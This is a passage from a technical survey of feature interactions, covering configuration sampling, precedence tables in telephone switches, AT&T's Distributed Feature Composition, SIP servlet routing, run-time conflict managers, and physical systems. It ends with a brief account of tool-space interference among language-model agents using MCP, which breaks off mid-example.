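Since every configuration takes time to build and test, researchers have competed for two decades to cover all pairs with fewer of them. Until recently they could compare a new sample only with earlier ones, and didn't know how small a sample could be. *How Low Can We Go?* (Krupke, Perk and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate a lower limit. Two combinations of options that can't occur in the same configuration must be in different tests. In the table for `ls`, the four combinations of sorting and listing subdirectories exclude each other, so covering every pair takes at least four tests. A system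 with many constraints can have a much larger set of mutually exclusive combinations, which raises the limit.

Their program, SampLNS, improves a sample by repeatedly deleting some of its configurations and searching for the smallest set of replacements that covers the missing pairs. It also looks for larger sets of mutually exclusive combinations. When such a set is as large as the sample, no smaller sample exists. Krupke and colleagues tried the program on 47 systems. It reliably found smaller samples than earlier methods for 85 per cent of them and proved that its sample was the smallest possible for 63 per cent, including a system with 1,179 features.

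Krupke and colleagues compare the sizes of samples, not the faults they find. Every sample of this kind finds the two-option faults if the tests trigger them, but a smaller sample happens to include fewer sets of three or four options, so it may miss faults like the four-option one in JHipster more often. Testers could use some of the effort saved to cover sets of three options.

A covering array also treats all pairs of options alike, even if two options are unrelated in the code. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code*, describe a tool called CoPro that analyzes the code first. For each option, it records which variables and functions the optional code declares, assigns, uses or destroys. It then looks for settings under which one piece of code uses something that should have been prepared by another piece,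 which those settings leave out. CoPro counts these possible errors in each configuration of an existing sample and puts the configurations with the most first.

In the TWL4030 example, CoPro records that the driver uses the pointer whenever the driver is on, and that the pointer gets its address only if OF_IRQ is on. The version of the code that Nguyen and colleagues use has another fault. If the option OF_DEVICE is on, the driver calls a function that exists only when SPARC, an option for a type of processor, is off. A configuration with OF_IRQ off and the driver, OF_DEVICE and SPARC on therefore has two possible violations. In a sample of seven configurations, CoPro ranks this one as the most suspicious. An older method, which first tests the configurations that differ most from each other, ranks it last and finds its first fault on the fourth test.

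Nguyen and colleagues tested CoPro on Abal and colleagues' database. CoPro placed a faulty configuration among the first three in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for the older method and 26 per cent for a random order. It also found 17 interaction faults in the same code that the database did not include, and four more bugs and flaws in large open-source programs. The 17 are the more impressive result because researchers had already examined this code by hand.

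The database suited CoPro well, because a quarter of the bugs in it are missing or conflicting declarations, which CoPro checks for. CoPro can't detect a conflict between features that share no variables or functions, such as the conflict over the "#" key between credit-card calling and voice mail, which run on different machines. It also only ranks the configurations in an existing sample, so it can't add a faulty one that the sample lacks.

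*Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* takes a similar approach with a tool that runs the program on symbolic inputs, which stand for many possible values at once. The tool records when one feature's code reads or overwrites memory that another feature's code wrote. In three small product lines with 19 known unwanted interactions, it detected 75 to 100 per cent of them without a specification.

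Two features can share data without causing harm, so someone still has to decide which of the reported pairs are faults. The tool VarXplorer helps people judge suspicious pairs. In an experiment with 24 participants, it made them more than three times faster.

### When the combination is only slower

Some interactions change how fast a program runs without making it fail. Suppose a backup program takes 100 seconds, encryption adds 20 and compression adds 10. With both on, one would expect 130 seconds. If the program compresses the files first, there is less data to encrypt, and it may take only 122. The interaction is then worth −8 seconds. With e and c equal to 1 when encryption and compression are on and 0 when they are off, the running time is

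T = 100 + 20e + 10c − 8ec

According to *Causality in Configurable Software Systems*, Siegmund and colleagues (2012) estimate equations of this kind by timing a sample of configurations and using linear regression to find the coefficients that fit best. They don't need the source code. The equation then predicts the speed of unmeasured configurations, so a customer who sets a limit, such as two minutes, can find the ones likely to be too slow.

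An equation for 20 options has one coefficient for the base program, 20 for the single options and 190 for the pairs. Without further assumptions, estimating all 211 takes at least 211 measurements, many more than the eight tests that cover every pair. A smaller sample is enough only if most pairs have no effect on speed, or if the tester can tell in advance which ones do.

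## Preventing interactions by architecture and precedence

All the methods described so far take the features as they are and look for conflicts among them. Designers can also restrict how features can affect each other, so that fewer combinations need analysis. Calder and colleagues found only two clear trends among the software engineering methods they reviewed, filtering and this attempt to allow only safe arrangements. The simplest restriction is *precedence*, a fixed order that determines which feature acts first or alone when several could respond.

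### The tables in a telephone switch

Cisco's *Feature Interactions* (2007) is a chapter from the manual of the BTS 10200, a telephone switch for internet-based networks. The switch divides a call into steps and has *trigger detection points* where a feature can take over. It reaches one of these points when the called line is busy. If the subscriber has two features that respond there, the switch consults a precedence table.

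One entry in this table gives call waiting priority over call forwarding on busy. This settles Bob's conflict from the first section, so Dave's call waits at Bob's line. Call waiting can handle only one extra call, so if somebody else rings while Dave is waiting, the switch forwards that call to Carol. It also forwards a call that arrives while Bob is dialling, when call waiting can't operate.

The longest part of the table covers the point just before the switch tries the called line. For nine of the features at that point, the table sets an order for every pair, 36 in all. Selective call rejection, which refuses callers on a list, comes first, so the switch rejects an unwanted caller before any forwarding feature can send the call to another telephone.

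Features that respond at different points in a call need no precedence entry. Unconditional forwarding acts before the switch checks whether the line is busy, so call waiting never activates.

A second table lists *inhibitions*, where one feature disables others while it is in use. For example, an emergency call disables call waiting so that no tone interrupts it. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012) documents the same kind of rule by listing what disables call waiting. On an Avaya system, call waiting is unavailable on a single-line telephone if another call is already waiting, if automatic callback is active, or if either of two data protection features is on. People also can't answer a waiting call with call pickup, a feature for answering a colleague's ringing telephone.

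### Why the tables need revisiting

A table covers only the features that existed when it was written. Adding a tenth feature to Cisco's nine creates nine new pairs, and someone has to decide each one, much as the engineers in *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* did in 1989. A single ranking reduces this work because once engineers place the new feature between two old ones, its order relative to the other seven follows.

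However, a footnote to Cisco's table shows that priorities between pairs of features don't always hold when a subscriber has three. In pairs, distinctive ringing, which marks calls from selected numbers, has priority over anonymous call rejection, and both have priority over unconditional forwarding. But if a subscriber has all three, forwarding comes first. This order can't be worked out from the pairwise priorities, and Cisco gives no reason for it.

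In another footnote's example, a subscriber turns on both Do Not Disturb and Call Forwarding on Busy. The switch then forwards all his incoming calls, even when his line is idle, presumably because Do Not Disturb makes the line count as busy. The subscriber may want this, but neither feature's name would lead him to expect it.

Sometimes no order of precedence works well enough, so engineers write a new feature. For example, calling number delivery sends nothing during or after a call waiting tone, so a subscriber already on a call can't see who is waiting. The switch therefore has a separate feature, caller ID with call waiting, which takes precedence over plain call waiting.

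Telephone companies that bought the switch could not change either table. Cisco advised them to be ready to tell subscribers which feature takes precedence. For example, a customer with call waiting who forwarded his calls to a secretary to avoid hearing tones would still hear them unless he dialled a code to cancel call waiting.

### Priorities in place of exceptions

Zave uses features for busy lines to show what precedence achieves as a composition operator. Each of these "busy treatments" has an action, an enabling condition and a priority. When a line is busy, the operator finds every treatment whose condition is true and carries out only the one with the highest priority. Bob's two features, with the behaviour that Cisco describes, would look like this:

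| Feature | Enabling condition | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call waiting | Bob is in a conversation and no other call is waiting | Hold the call and play a tone | 2 |
| Forwarding on busy | Bob's line is busy | Send the call to Carol | 1 |

When Dave calls, both conditions are true and call waiting acts. When the next call arrives, only the second condition is true, so the call goes to Carol. The description of forwarding does not mention call waiting, and the developer of forwarding does not need to know that call waiting exists.

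Without the operator, adding call waiting would require editing forwarding. If E1 is the condition for the old feature and E2 the condition for a new one with higher priority, E1 must become "E1 and not E2". A third feature with a still higher priority would require adding "and not E3" to both. Ten busy treatments would need 45 such exceptions, nine of them in the feature with the lowest priority. With the operator, the developer of a new treatment gives it a priority and does not change the older ones.

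This is still a feature interaction, because forwarding would have handled Dave's call if Bob had no other feature. Zave stresses that the interaction is intentional and desirable, and that it would not occur without the operator.

Bredereke objects to such descriptions because they make the features explicit but leave their interactions implicit in the composition operator. Someone who reads only the description of forwarding will think Bob's calls go to Carol whenever his line is busy. The 45 exceptions would be tedious to maintain, but they would appear where readers would look for them. The operator is probably still better when features come from different teams, because otherwise each team would have to edit the others' work.

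### A call as a chain of boxes

The busy-treatment operator handles one event, but Michael Jackson and Zave wanted a rule covering whole calls. They conceived *Distributed Feature Composition* (DFC) in December 1996. According to *Distributed Feature Composition*, a history of the project on Zave's website, they spent 1997 developing a version for telephony and 1998 exploring applications and analysis.

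In DFC each feature is a *box*, a program that runs at the same time as the others. A call is a chain of boxes between two telephones. Each link in the chain is a simple internal call that one box places and the next receives. Bond, Cheung and colleagues call these links "little telephone calls" in a 2005 talk, *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*. Signals travel both ways along each link, which has a queue of unlimited length because something new can happen at either end, or in the middle, at any time.

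A *router* assembles the chain. The caller's telephone sends a setup signal that contains the caller's address (the source) and the dialled address (the target). The router looks up which features the caller subscribes to and sends the signal to the first of them in precedence order. When that box sends the signal on, the router uses the history stored in the signal to choose the next box. The signal passes through the caller's features, then through those of the person called, again in precedence order, and finally reaches that person's telephone.

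A box can influence the rest of the chain only by changing the setup signal in a few permitted ways. A forwarding box, for instance, replaces the target address, and the router then looks up the new target's features. This would prevent a failure on Zave's list, in which Bob forwards his calls to Carol and her telephone rings even though she has turned on do not disturb, because the system doesn't apply that feature to forwarded calls. DFC includes Carol's do-not-disturb box in the chain no matter how the call reached her.

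A box with nothing to do must also be *transparent*, passing every signal on unchanged so that the rest of the chain behaves as if the box were absent. Each box must do its own work without help from other boxes, and its program must not refer to whatever is at the other end of its links, which may be a telephone or another box. Designers can therefore add or remove a box without editing the others.

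The order of the boxes determines which one handles a signal first. The setup signal travels from the caller, so the box nearest the caller handles it first. A signal that the line is busy or that nobody has answered travels the other way, so the box nearest the called telephone handles it first. If that box applies its own treatment, it can stop the signal from reaching the boxes nearer the caller. A box's position in the chain therefore sets its priority, as the priority numbers did in the busy-treatment example.

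### One call through three boxes

Suppose Bob subscribes to call blocking, voice mail and selective call forwarding, which forwards calls only from people on a list. Alice is on the list, and Bob has chosen Carol's telephone as the destination. Carol has no features of her own. The designer has put the boxes in this order:

Caller → call blocking → voice mail → selective forwarding → Bob's telephone

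When Alice calls, the setup signal reaches the call blocking box first. She isn't on the blocked list, so the box passes the signal on and stays transparent. Voice mail also passes it on but remains in the chain and waits for the outcome. Selective forwarding finds Alice on its list and replaces Bob's address with Carol's, so the router connects the chain to Carol's telephone, which rings.

Nobody answers, so a no-answer signal passes back through the forwarding box, which has already forwarded the call, to Bob's voice mail. The voice mail prompts Alice for a message, and she leaves one.

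If the designer had put selective forwarding before voice mail, the forwarding box would replace Bob's address before the router reached his voice mail. Carol has no features, so the router would go straight to her telephone. If nobody answered, Alice would hear ringing until she gave up. Neither box has changed, and calls from people who aren't on the forwarding list work the same way in both orders.

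Swapping the order of call blocking and voice mail causes the failure described earlier, in which a blocked caller leaves a message. In the original order, the blocking box stops the setup signal before it reaches voice mail, so voice mail never becomes part of the call. In the reverse order, voice mail is already in the chain when the call is blocked, so it detects no answer and offers to take a message.

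Zave wants subscribers to be able to combine these three features freely with two more. Quiet Time asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects them if it isn't. Parallel Ringing rings several telephones at once, and sends a busy signal only when every attempt has failed. She lists four things that could go wrong among the five features. In a chain of boxes, the order of two boxes can prevent each of them:

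| Failure | Order that prevents it, from the caller's end |
|---|---|
| A blocked caller leaves a message | Call blocking, voice mail |
| Nobody answers a forwarded call, and voice mail is unavailable | Voice mail, selective forwarding |
| Quiet Time disconnects a caller whose call should have been forwarded | Selective forwarding, Quiet Time |
| One busy telephone triggers voice mail while others are still ringing | Voice mail, Parallel Ringing |

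Only three of the 120 possible orders of the five boxes satisfy all four rows. In two of the three, Parallel Ringing comes before Quiet Time, so it rings the other telephones before the caller has said whether the call is urgent. The best order is therefore call blocking, voice mail, selective forwarding, Quiet Time and Parallel Ringing.

The order alone is not enough, because the boxes must also interpret each other's signals correctly. Quiet Time plays an announcement to the caller before any telephone rings. If voice mail treated this announcement as Bob answering, it would stop waiting, and an urgent caller who got no answer couldn't leave a message. The conference system that tried to reach Alice through Find Me made the same mistake.

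### Use at AT&T

In their review, Calder and colleagues listed DFC as one of only two methods for avoiding interactions that had been tried at industrial scale. They considered the published evidence on software engineering methods too limited to support strong conclusions.

AT&T's researchers built a version of DFC for internet telephony in 1999. They later used it for the advanced features of CallVantage, AT&T's first public internet telephone service. They delivered eleven features for the first customer trial within two months of starting the project. The service eventually had 100,000 customers. The team then used DFC for the teleconferencing service that AT&T's staff used, which carried millions of user-minutes each working day, according to the project's history.

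Bond and colleagues say that CallVantage had 15 named features, usually with one type of box for each, and that a typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. Some boxes were adaptors that worked around faults in other equipment, and keeping them separate made them easy to remove once the equipment improved.

The team reports very few bugs in the feature code and little difficulty in adding or removing features in later releases. Most of the maintenance work came from connecting the service to other companies' immature equipment. Speed was a problem throughout the project, although by 2005 the software was about as fast as the alternatives.

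This is good evidence that a telephone company could run a public service on DFC. It is weaker evidence that DFC reduced the number of interactions, because the people reporting the results had built the system, gave no bug counts and had no second version of the service for comparison. They also analysed interactions while writing the requirements and code, so some of the credit may belong to that analysis, or to the team, which included one of DFC's inventors.

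### The SIP Servlet standard

Internet telephone services commonly use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) to set up calls. A *SIP servlet* is a Java program that handles SIP messages on a server, and one or more servlets can make up an application that provides a feature. The first version of the standard for these programs had rules for choosing a servlet within one application, but none for ordering the applications.

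BEA, a software company, requested a new version, which became final in August 2008 as the Java Community Process' *JSR 289* (2008). BEA wanted applications "written by unrelated parties" to work together on one call with predictable results. It also asked for a distinction between services for the caller and those for the person called, and for a standard way for the company running the server to control when and how applications are invoked. The expert group included AT&T, Avaya, Cisco, Ericsson and IBM.

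The resulting standard has an *application router*, which selects the next application but does none of the applications' own work. *Handling Distributed Feature Interactions in Enterprise SIP Application Servers* (Kolberg, Buford and colleagues, 2009) explains that the router places an application in the originating region if it serves the caller and in the terminating region if it serves the person called. A third region is for applications that serve no particular subscriber. An application can mark a request it sends as new or as the continuation of an existing one. The router uses this mark to determine whether to start another chain or extend the current one.

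This closely resembles DFC, but the request does not name it. According to the project's own history, the standard incorporated DFC. Kolberg and colleagues, most of whom worked at Avaya, independently describe DFC as the basis of the application router. Cheung and Purdy (2008), two members of the AT&T team, describe a router of this kind built on DFC.

Version 2.0 of the standard also kept this approach. Oracle's *Composing SIP Applications* says that the company's server fully implements that version's process for selecting and composing applications. Such a product lets a telephone company put features in order, but the telephone company still has to work out the right order. With Cisco's switch, the manufacturer had already decided it.

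### Where ordering fails

Choosing the order becomes harder as designers add features. The 15 features of CallVantage could be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders. Designers don't have to compare them all, because many pairs of features never respond to the same signal, but they have to know which pairs do. The wrong order produces no error message. In the example above, it would only leave Alice listening to a ringing tone.

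Some conflicts cannot be resolved by changing the order of the features. Call screening and call forwarding, for example, fail in either order. When a caller withholds her number from someone who subscribes to number delivery, the order of the feature boxes determines only whose preference is overridden.

The structure of a chain can also cause problems. In an example from Zave, a family holds a conference call to change its travel plans and adds the travel company's automated telephone line. Callers have to press buttons to use the line, but the conferencing feature absorbs the tones because it uses them for commands such as mute. Moving the conferencing box doesn't help, because it has to be between the family and the travel company to connect them.

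Precedence can also fail to help when a call passes through the features of two subscribers. In the sales department example, Bob's voice mail took a call that the department's feature should have sent to another salesperson. Bob's voice mail is nearer his telephone, so it is the first to detect that he hasn't answered, and rearranging Bob's own boxes would not change that. According to *About Feature Interaction*, a 2004 paper by Zave deals with interactions caused by changes of address. Her solution includes system-wide conventions that features must follow in addition to DFC's basic rules.

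Every supplier also has to accept the architecture. Bond and colleagues wrote that the industry, including AT&T, saw DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology" because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards. Running DFC inside a standard SIP server weakened the objection about standards.

Even a widely adopted standard does not prevent all feature interactions between companies. Kolberg and colleagues note that DFC is essentially designed for a single domain, where the router has the full history of the call, and offers no way to pass that history to another domain. Companies often put equipment at the edge of their networks to hide such information, and competing vendors are unlikely to disclose how their features work.

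Zave describes an office worker, Alice, who signs up for a new mobility service. Her office number forwards every call to the service, which forwards it to wherever she is. When she is in her office, the service sends the call to her office number, which sends it back. A single router with a record of the whole call could detect the loop. If the office exchange and the mobility service belong to different companies and share no call history, each can check only its own forwarding rule, and the conflict first appears when somebody calls Alice while she is in her office.

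## Resolving conflicts while the system runs

The loop between Alice's office exchange and her mobility service exists only because the two belong to different companies. *Off-line methods* analyse features before deployment and need at least a description of every feature, but neither company has a description of the other's. *Run-time methods* detect and resolve the conflict during the call, when the features interact.

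### Features that nobody could inspect

Deregulation required the established telephone companies to open their networks to outside firms. Calder and colleagues expected these firms to sell many similar services, release them quickly and keep the details secret. With new services constantly appearing, nobody could keep a complete list. Kolberg and Magill add that some services might come without any specification. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem*, assume that competing firms "cannot or will not exchange information".

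The old switches were a second obstacle. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Reiff-Marganiec, 2002) describes fragile programs that had grown over decades and often had outdated documentation. Engineers usually knew how a switch responded to external signals, but they could not safely change its code.

Xu points out that off-line methods still work for a group of services from one supplier. For services from different suppliers, Calder and colleagues concluded that only run-time methods could help, and only those that need no detailed knowledge of the services. They also asked who would be responsible when two companies' services clash. It could be the service providers, their suppliers, the network operator or even the customer. The answer affects where the resolution program goes, because an operator would put it in its network, while service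 providers would have to build it into their services.

### Managers that rely on stored knowledge

A *feature manager* is a program that sits between the switch and the features and controls which events reach which feature. *Feature interaction manager* (Brennan, 1995), a patent assigned to Ericsson, describes one. For each subscriber, the manager stores which features are available, which are active, which events they respond to and the current state of the connection. When an event arrives, the manager uses a decision tree to determine what to send to each feature. It can buffer later events until the features have finished with the first.

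Brennan objects to the usual lists of priorities and prohibitions because a customer who has paid for a feature should not lose it whenever a related one is in use. The manager he proposes allows subtler outcomes than a list does, but the network operator still has to program those outcomes, and so has to know how the features behave.

Other early managers used tables, some with an entry for each feature and some with an entry for each pair of features. In a competitive market, the operator might not be able to fill in either kind of table.

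Tsang and Magill found a way to collect the information without asking the supplier. They ran each feature alone in an isolated network, recorded its behaviour and stored the record for a manager on the live network to use. This also works for an old switch if one treats the whole switch as one feature. Reiff-Marganiec doubts that isolation is always practical. The records also don't cover features at other exchanges that may take part in the call.

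### Trying each response before choosing

Marples and Magill's manager, first published in 1998, needs no stored descriptions. According to Reiff-Marganiec, each feature runs inside a wrapper called a *cocoon*, which passes messages between the feature and the manager, so nobody has to change the feature itself.

In the earlier example, Bob has call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Dave calls while Bob is talking to Alice, and the basic call software reports that the line is busy. The manager signals every cocoon to start a transaction, and each cocoon copies its feature so that it can restore the feature's current state later. The manager then sends the busy event to all the features and collects their responses.

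If no feature responds, the call continues as it would without a manager, and Dave hears the busy tone. Here two features respond. Call waiting would have the switch hold the call and play a tone to Bob, and forwarding would have it send the call to Carol. Whenever more than one feature responds to an event, the manager treats the responses as an interaction.

Neither response has reached a telephone yet. The manager feeds call waiting's response to the copies, in case it triggers another feature, and keeps feeding back what they produce until they produce nothing more. The resulting sequence of messages is one branch of a tree. The manager then *rolls back* the copies to their earlier state and feeds them forwarding's response, which gives another branch. Once the tree is complete, the manager selects a branch and *commits* it, sending that branch's messages to the telephones and putting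 the features in the matching states.

In the 1998 version, a simple precedence scheme selected the branch. In Marples's later thesis, the network operator chose instead. The first time an interaction occurred, the system showed the operator the possible branches and stored the decision for the next time. This would suit frequent conflicts, though the first caller might wait a long time.

The manager can report an interaction where there is no conflict, for example when one feature plays an announcement and another displays the same information. It can also miss an interaction, for example when unconditional forwarding keeps a call from reaching call waiting. The manager then gets only one response, so it cannot detect that a second feature was prevented from acting.

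The method also requires more of the network. If an old switch's software can't be copied, engineers have to reset the switch and replay the earlier messages to restore its state, much as a database recovers from a failure. The manager also has to observe the messages of everyone on the call. This is possible in a company's private exchange but not in the public network, where each end of a call may be on a different switch, so the manager can miss a forwarding loop.

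### Rules in place of the operator

Reiff-Marganiec wanted the manager to choose a branch without human input. His version builds a larger tree, with branches that mix several features' messages in different orders, and then applies two kinds of rule.

One kind of rule forbids certain combinations of messages. For example, a branch may not charge for the same call under both reverse charging and split billing, or start a call after the caller has entered a wrong PIN. The other kind does not depend on what the messages mean. It removes duplicate branches and keeps those that let the most features act. If several are left, it can use priorities or take the first.

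For Bob's busy line, one rule forbids any branch that contains more than one busy treatment. This removes the branches in which the switch both holds Dave's call and forwards it. Two branches remain, one with only call waiting and one with only forwarding. Each satisfies one feature, so the choice between them depends on a priority or on which comes first in the tree. The rules don't account for whether Bob minds hearing tones during a conversation.

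In 105 cases with two features, four forbidden patterns resolved every interaction that needed resolving. Reiff-Marganiec identified the patterns by analysing the same kind of trees and judged the results himself, which weakens the evidence. The same rules also worked for several larger combinations of features, which is more encouraging. He acknowledges that there is no general way to tell whether a set of rules is complete.

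His prototype ran on a 450 MHz Pentium III. The table shows how long it took to build some of the trees, counting the basic call software as one of the features.

| Features that respond | Nodes in the tree | Seconds to build it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 162 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6,810 | 3.76 |
| 6 | 866 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 44,066 | 32.24 |

The tree for six features is smaller than the one for five because its size also depends on how many messages each feature sends. A caller will not wait 32 seconds for a switch to resolve a conflict. When the prototype discarded forbidden branches while building the tree, the largest case took 18.96 seconds, of which one slow look-up function used 17.56. Reiff-Marganiec expected a better data structure to remove most of the look-up time. The remaining 1.4 seconds might be tolerable, but he had not built the faster version or tried the method on a working public switch,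 which handles many calls at once.

### When one feature sets off another

Forbidden patterns suit features that respond to the same event. *Hybrid Solutions for Feature Interaction Detection and Resolution*, by Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, combines them with a second method for features that act one after the other. The second method describes each feature by the person it belongs to and the connection before and after the feature acts.

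Suppose Bob has a feature that returns calls he could not take, and call screening that blocks calls from his line to Alice. Alice rings while he is busy. The two features are then:

Return call (Bob): Alice → Bob becomes Bob → Alice

Call screening (Bob): Bob → Alice becomes Bob → announcement

The first feature produces exactly the connection that the second one replaces, and the second ends in an announcement instead of a conversation. One of four rules identifies this pattern as a conflict. Another identifies loops, in which each feature's result is the other's starting point. This is how the method would represent two lines that forward to each other:

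Forwarding (Bob): Alice → Bob becomes Alice → Carol

Forwarding (Carol): Alice → Carol becomes Alice → Bob

The descriptions are short enough to work out by watching a feature through its cocoon, so the supplier doesn't have to provide them. Kolberg and Magill first used the same notation off-line, as a filter.

In a trial with ten features, Kolberg and colleagues listed 49 interaction scenarios. The message rules handled 28 of them, and the team reports that these rules produced the best solution every time. The connection method handled the other 21, though the team says the decision was sometimes subjective. Unlike the detection contests, the trial had no outside committee to check the answers.

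Such methods are *hybrid* because engineers work out general rules beforehand and a program applies them during the call. The engineers don't have to analyse each pair of features, but somebody must still understand what the messages mean. This was fairly easy for telephone systems because they use few messages, and most have obvious meanings.

### Features that negotiate

A feature manager can only choose among the responses that the features offer. Griffeth and Velthuijsen (1994) proposed a method that looks for a compromise instead. Each feature or user has an *agent*, a program that negotiates for it. One agent proposes how to handle the call, and the others accept or make counter-proposals until they find one they all accept.

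Suppose Alice withholds her number and Bob refuses calls from people he can't identify. Alice's agent proposes a call without a number, and Bob's agent rejects it. Alice's agent then offers to display her name instead. If Bob's agent accepts, the call can go ahead, because Bob knows who is calling and Alice's number stays private.

The agents can negotiate directly or through a negotiator, which can suggest solutions that worked in the past. Alternatively, an arbitrator can receive the wishes of both sides and decide alone. Griffeth and Velthuijsen concentrated on using a negotiator. *A Negotation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment* builds on their work and gives each user an agent that also handles the details of setting up a call.

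Buhr and colleagues used a *blackboard*, a shared data area where each agent writes what it intends to do. Other agents can change the entries until they reach a common goal. Mitel adopted the technique in a commercial product, MediaPath. In Amer and colleagues' version, each agent rates a goal's desirability from 0 to 100 and adjusts the rating as the call progresses and other agents' ratings change. If a conflict remains, the event with the highest rating takes precedence.

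Calder and colleagues point out that negotiation relies on prior knowledge, as a table does, but the knowledge is hidden in the agents. Somebody has to tell Alice's agent that she doesn't mind showing her name, and Bob's agent that a name is enough for him. The agents also need a common language for making proposals, and telephone networks of the 1990s gave features almost no way to communicate with each other.

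The methods differ mainly in how much somebody has to know before the call:

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Work during the call | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with tables | Each feature, or each pair | Look up an entry | Little published evidence |
| Tsang and Magill | A recording of each feature alone | Compare behaviour with the recordings | Laboratory testbed |
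| Marples and Magill | None about the features | Build a tree, then choose a branch | DESK, a laboratory testbed |
| Reiff-Marganiec | The meaning of the messages | Build a tree and apply rules | Prototype, with features from DESK |
| Negotiating agents | Which goals conflict and which compromises are acceptable | Exchange proposals | Touring Machine, an experimental platform |
| Blackboard | The same | Read and revise shared entries | MediaPath |

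### The cost of ending a call

Calder and colleagues found that the methods with the most prior knowledge gave the best resolutions. A manager that only observes messages can detect that two features would both handle Dave's call, but the right choice between them depends on why Bob subscribed to them. This knowledge was hardest to get in the market that had made run-time methods necessary.

Many run-time methods therefore used the simplest resolution, which was to end the call. Calder and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a single call costs very little and ending it at worst annoys the people involved. An elaborate search for a better outcome would slow down the switch, and the result might still confuse them.

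Their defence is good for rare conflicts, such as a collision between two copies of Call ASAP, or for a forwarding loop in which no telephone would ever ring. It is weaker in Bob's case, because every call to his busy line triggers both features, so the switch would cut off Dave each time he tried again. Bob would be paying for two features, and his callers would be no better off than with the plain busy tone. This is an extreme case of Brennan's objection to blocking a feature that a customer has bought.

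According to Calder and colleagues, by 2002 there was still only about one publication on run-time methods for every two on software engineering methods and four on formal methods. They could find only two industrial implementations, Touring Machine and MediaPath, and neither came with a conclusive study of its use. They suspected that engineers could still deal with most interactions at the design stage and that changes to the network cost too much.

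They nevertheless expected run-time methods to become more important. They thought negotiation had the most potential because internet telephony would let services communicate. The SIP Servlet standard later used a more modest method, arranging the applications in sequence.

### Conflicts in a physical environment

Calder and colleagues also expected feature interactions in cars and networked homes. In one of their examples, a thief hits the front of a parked car. The safety feature treats the impact as an accident and unlocks all the doors to let passengers out and rescuers in, even though the security feature is supposed to keep the doors locked. A carmaker can test for this as long as it controls all the software, but Calder and colleagues warned that internet-connected cars might also run other companies' services.

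The run-time methods for telephones don't transfer easily to systems such as cars. Marples and Magill's manager can try a response on copies of the features because nothing has happened yet to the telephones. To do the same in a car, it would need a reliable prediction of how the car and the traffic around it would react, because it can't undo braking. Ending the call also has no equivalent in a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, where switching off both features may be more dangerous than carrying out either request.

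Movement has one advantage over call forwarding because designers can often compare or combine the requests. Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to reach the set speed, while a feature that keeps a safe distance requests −2. Designers can attach a rule to the acceleration variable, such as "use the lowest acceleration requested". The car then slows down at 2 metres per second squared. If someone adds a speed-limit feature that requests −0.5, the same rule still gives −2, and nobody has to compare the new feature with the other two.

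Designers need a rule for each variable instead of a decision for each pair of features. They must still choose each rule carefully, because the lowest acceleration is not always the safest, for example when another vehicle is approaching fast from behind. Separate rules can also combine badly. If one feature requests braking in the lane and another requests steering round an obstacle without braking, the car might brake hard in the middle of the turn, which neither feature requested. Researchers who tested this approach in a driving simulator therefore extended it to resolve linked variables together and to keep the results smooth over time.

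Some conflicts in a home cannot be detected from any single variable. Calder and colleagues distinguish services that control the same appliance from services whose appliances affect each other. When two services send different settings to one heater, a rule for the heater can determine which setting applies. But if one service turns on the heater while another opens a window to let in fresh air, the commands go to different devices. To detect this conflict, a program needs information that both devices affect the room's temperature.

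Winner-takes-all methods select one feature and disable the others. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* criticises them for systems such as autonomous drones, where several of the conflicting features may be important. It proposes weakening the requirements at runtime instead.

Suppose a drone must fly between a wall and a second drone that are 12 metres apart. One feature requires a distance of at least 10 metres from the other drone, and another requires at least 6 metres from the wall. Together they need 16 metres, so the drone can't satisfy both. Giving the first feature priority puts the drone 2 metres from the wall, while giving the second priority puts it 6 metres from the other drone. If *x* is the drone's distance from the wall, the shortfalls are *x* − 2 metres for the first feature and 6 − *x* metres for the second. The larger shortfall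 is smallest at *x* = 4, where the drone is 2 metres short of each requirement.

This treats a metre from the wall as equal to a metre from the other drone. If the program instead measures each shortfall as a fraction of the required distance, the best position is 4.5 metres from the wall and 7.5 from the other drone, which gives each feature 75 per cent of the distance it requires. Someone has to choose the scale, and the choice matters more when the requirements concern different things, such as distance and battery life.

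Many of the properties in earlier sections can't be partly satisfied. A call to a blocked number either connects or doesn't, and an e-mail client either encrypts a message or doesn't. When features conflict over such a property, a program still has to give one feature priority or find a compromise that somebody has approved in advance.

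## Interactions measured in systems built from language models

Developers now assemble software from *language models*, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer requests in words. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses its next action. An *AI service* is any software component built on a trained model, such as an agent or a filter. The components often come from suppliers who know nothing of each other's work, as they did in the telephone market after deregulation.

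Under the standard definition, a failure counts as an interaction only if each part satisfies its own property when run alone. A language model can complete a task on one run and fail on the next, so whether it satisfies a property has to be judged by its success rate. An experiment must therefore measure the parts alone as well as together, because failures of the combination may come from a component that also fails often alone.

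### Tools that get in each other's way

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an agent use tools from any supplier. A supplier runs an MCP *server*, which gives the agent a list of tools with their names and descriptions. The agent's language model reads the list and chooses a tool.

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where reasonable tools or agents make a system less effective when they are present together. The system may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail. Easterbrook and Payne, in *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the same research, define it as a drop in task performance when a reasonable agent or tool is added. This is close to the standard definition of feature interaction, although it also covers cases where the system succeeds but takes longer or costs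 more.

Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an *orchestrator* gives work to the others. One agent browses the web and another runs commands in a terminal. A developer adds a third that uses the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. For any task involving GitHub, the orchestrator can now choose any of the three agents at every step.

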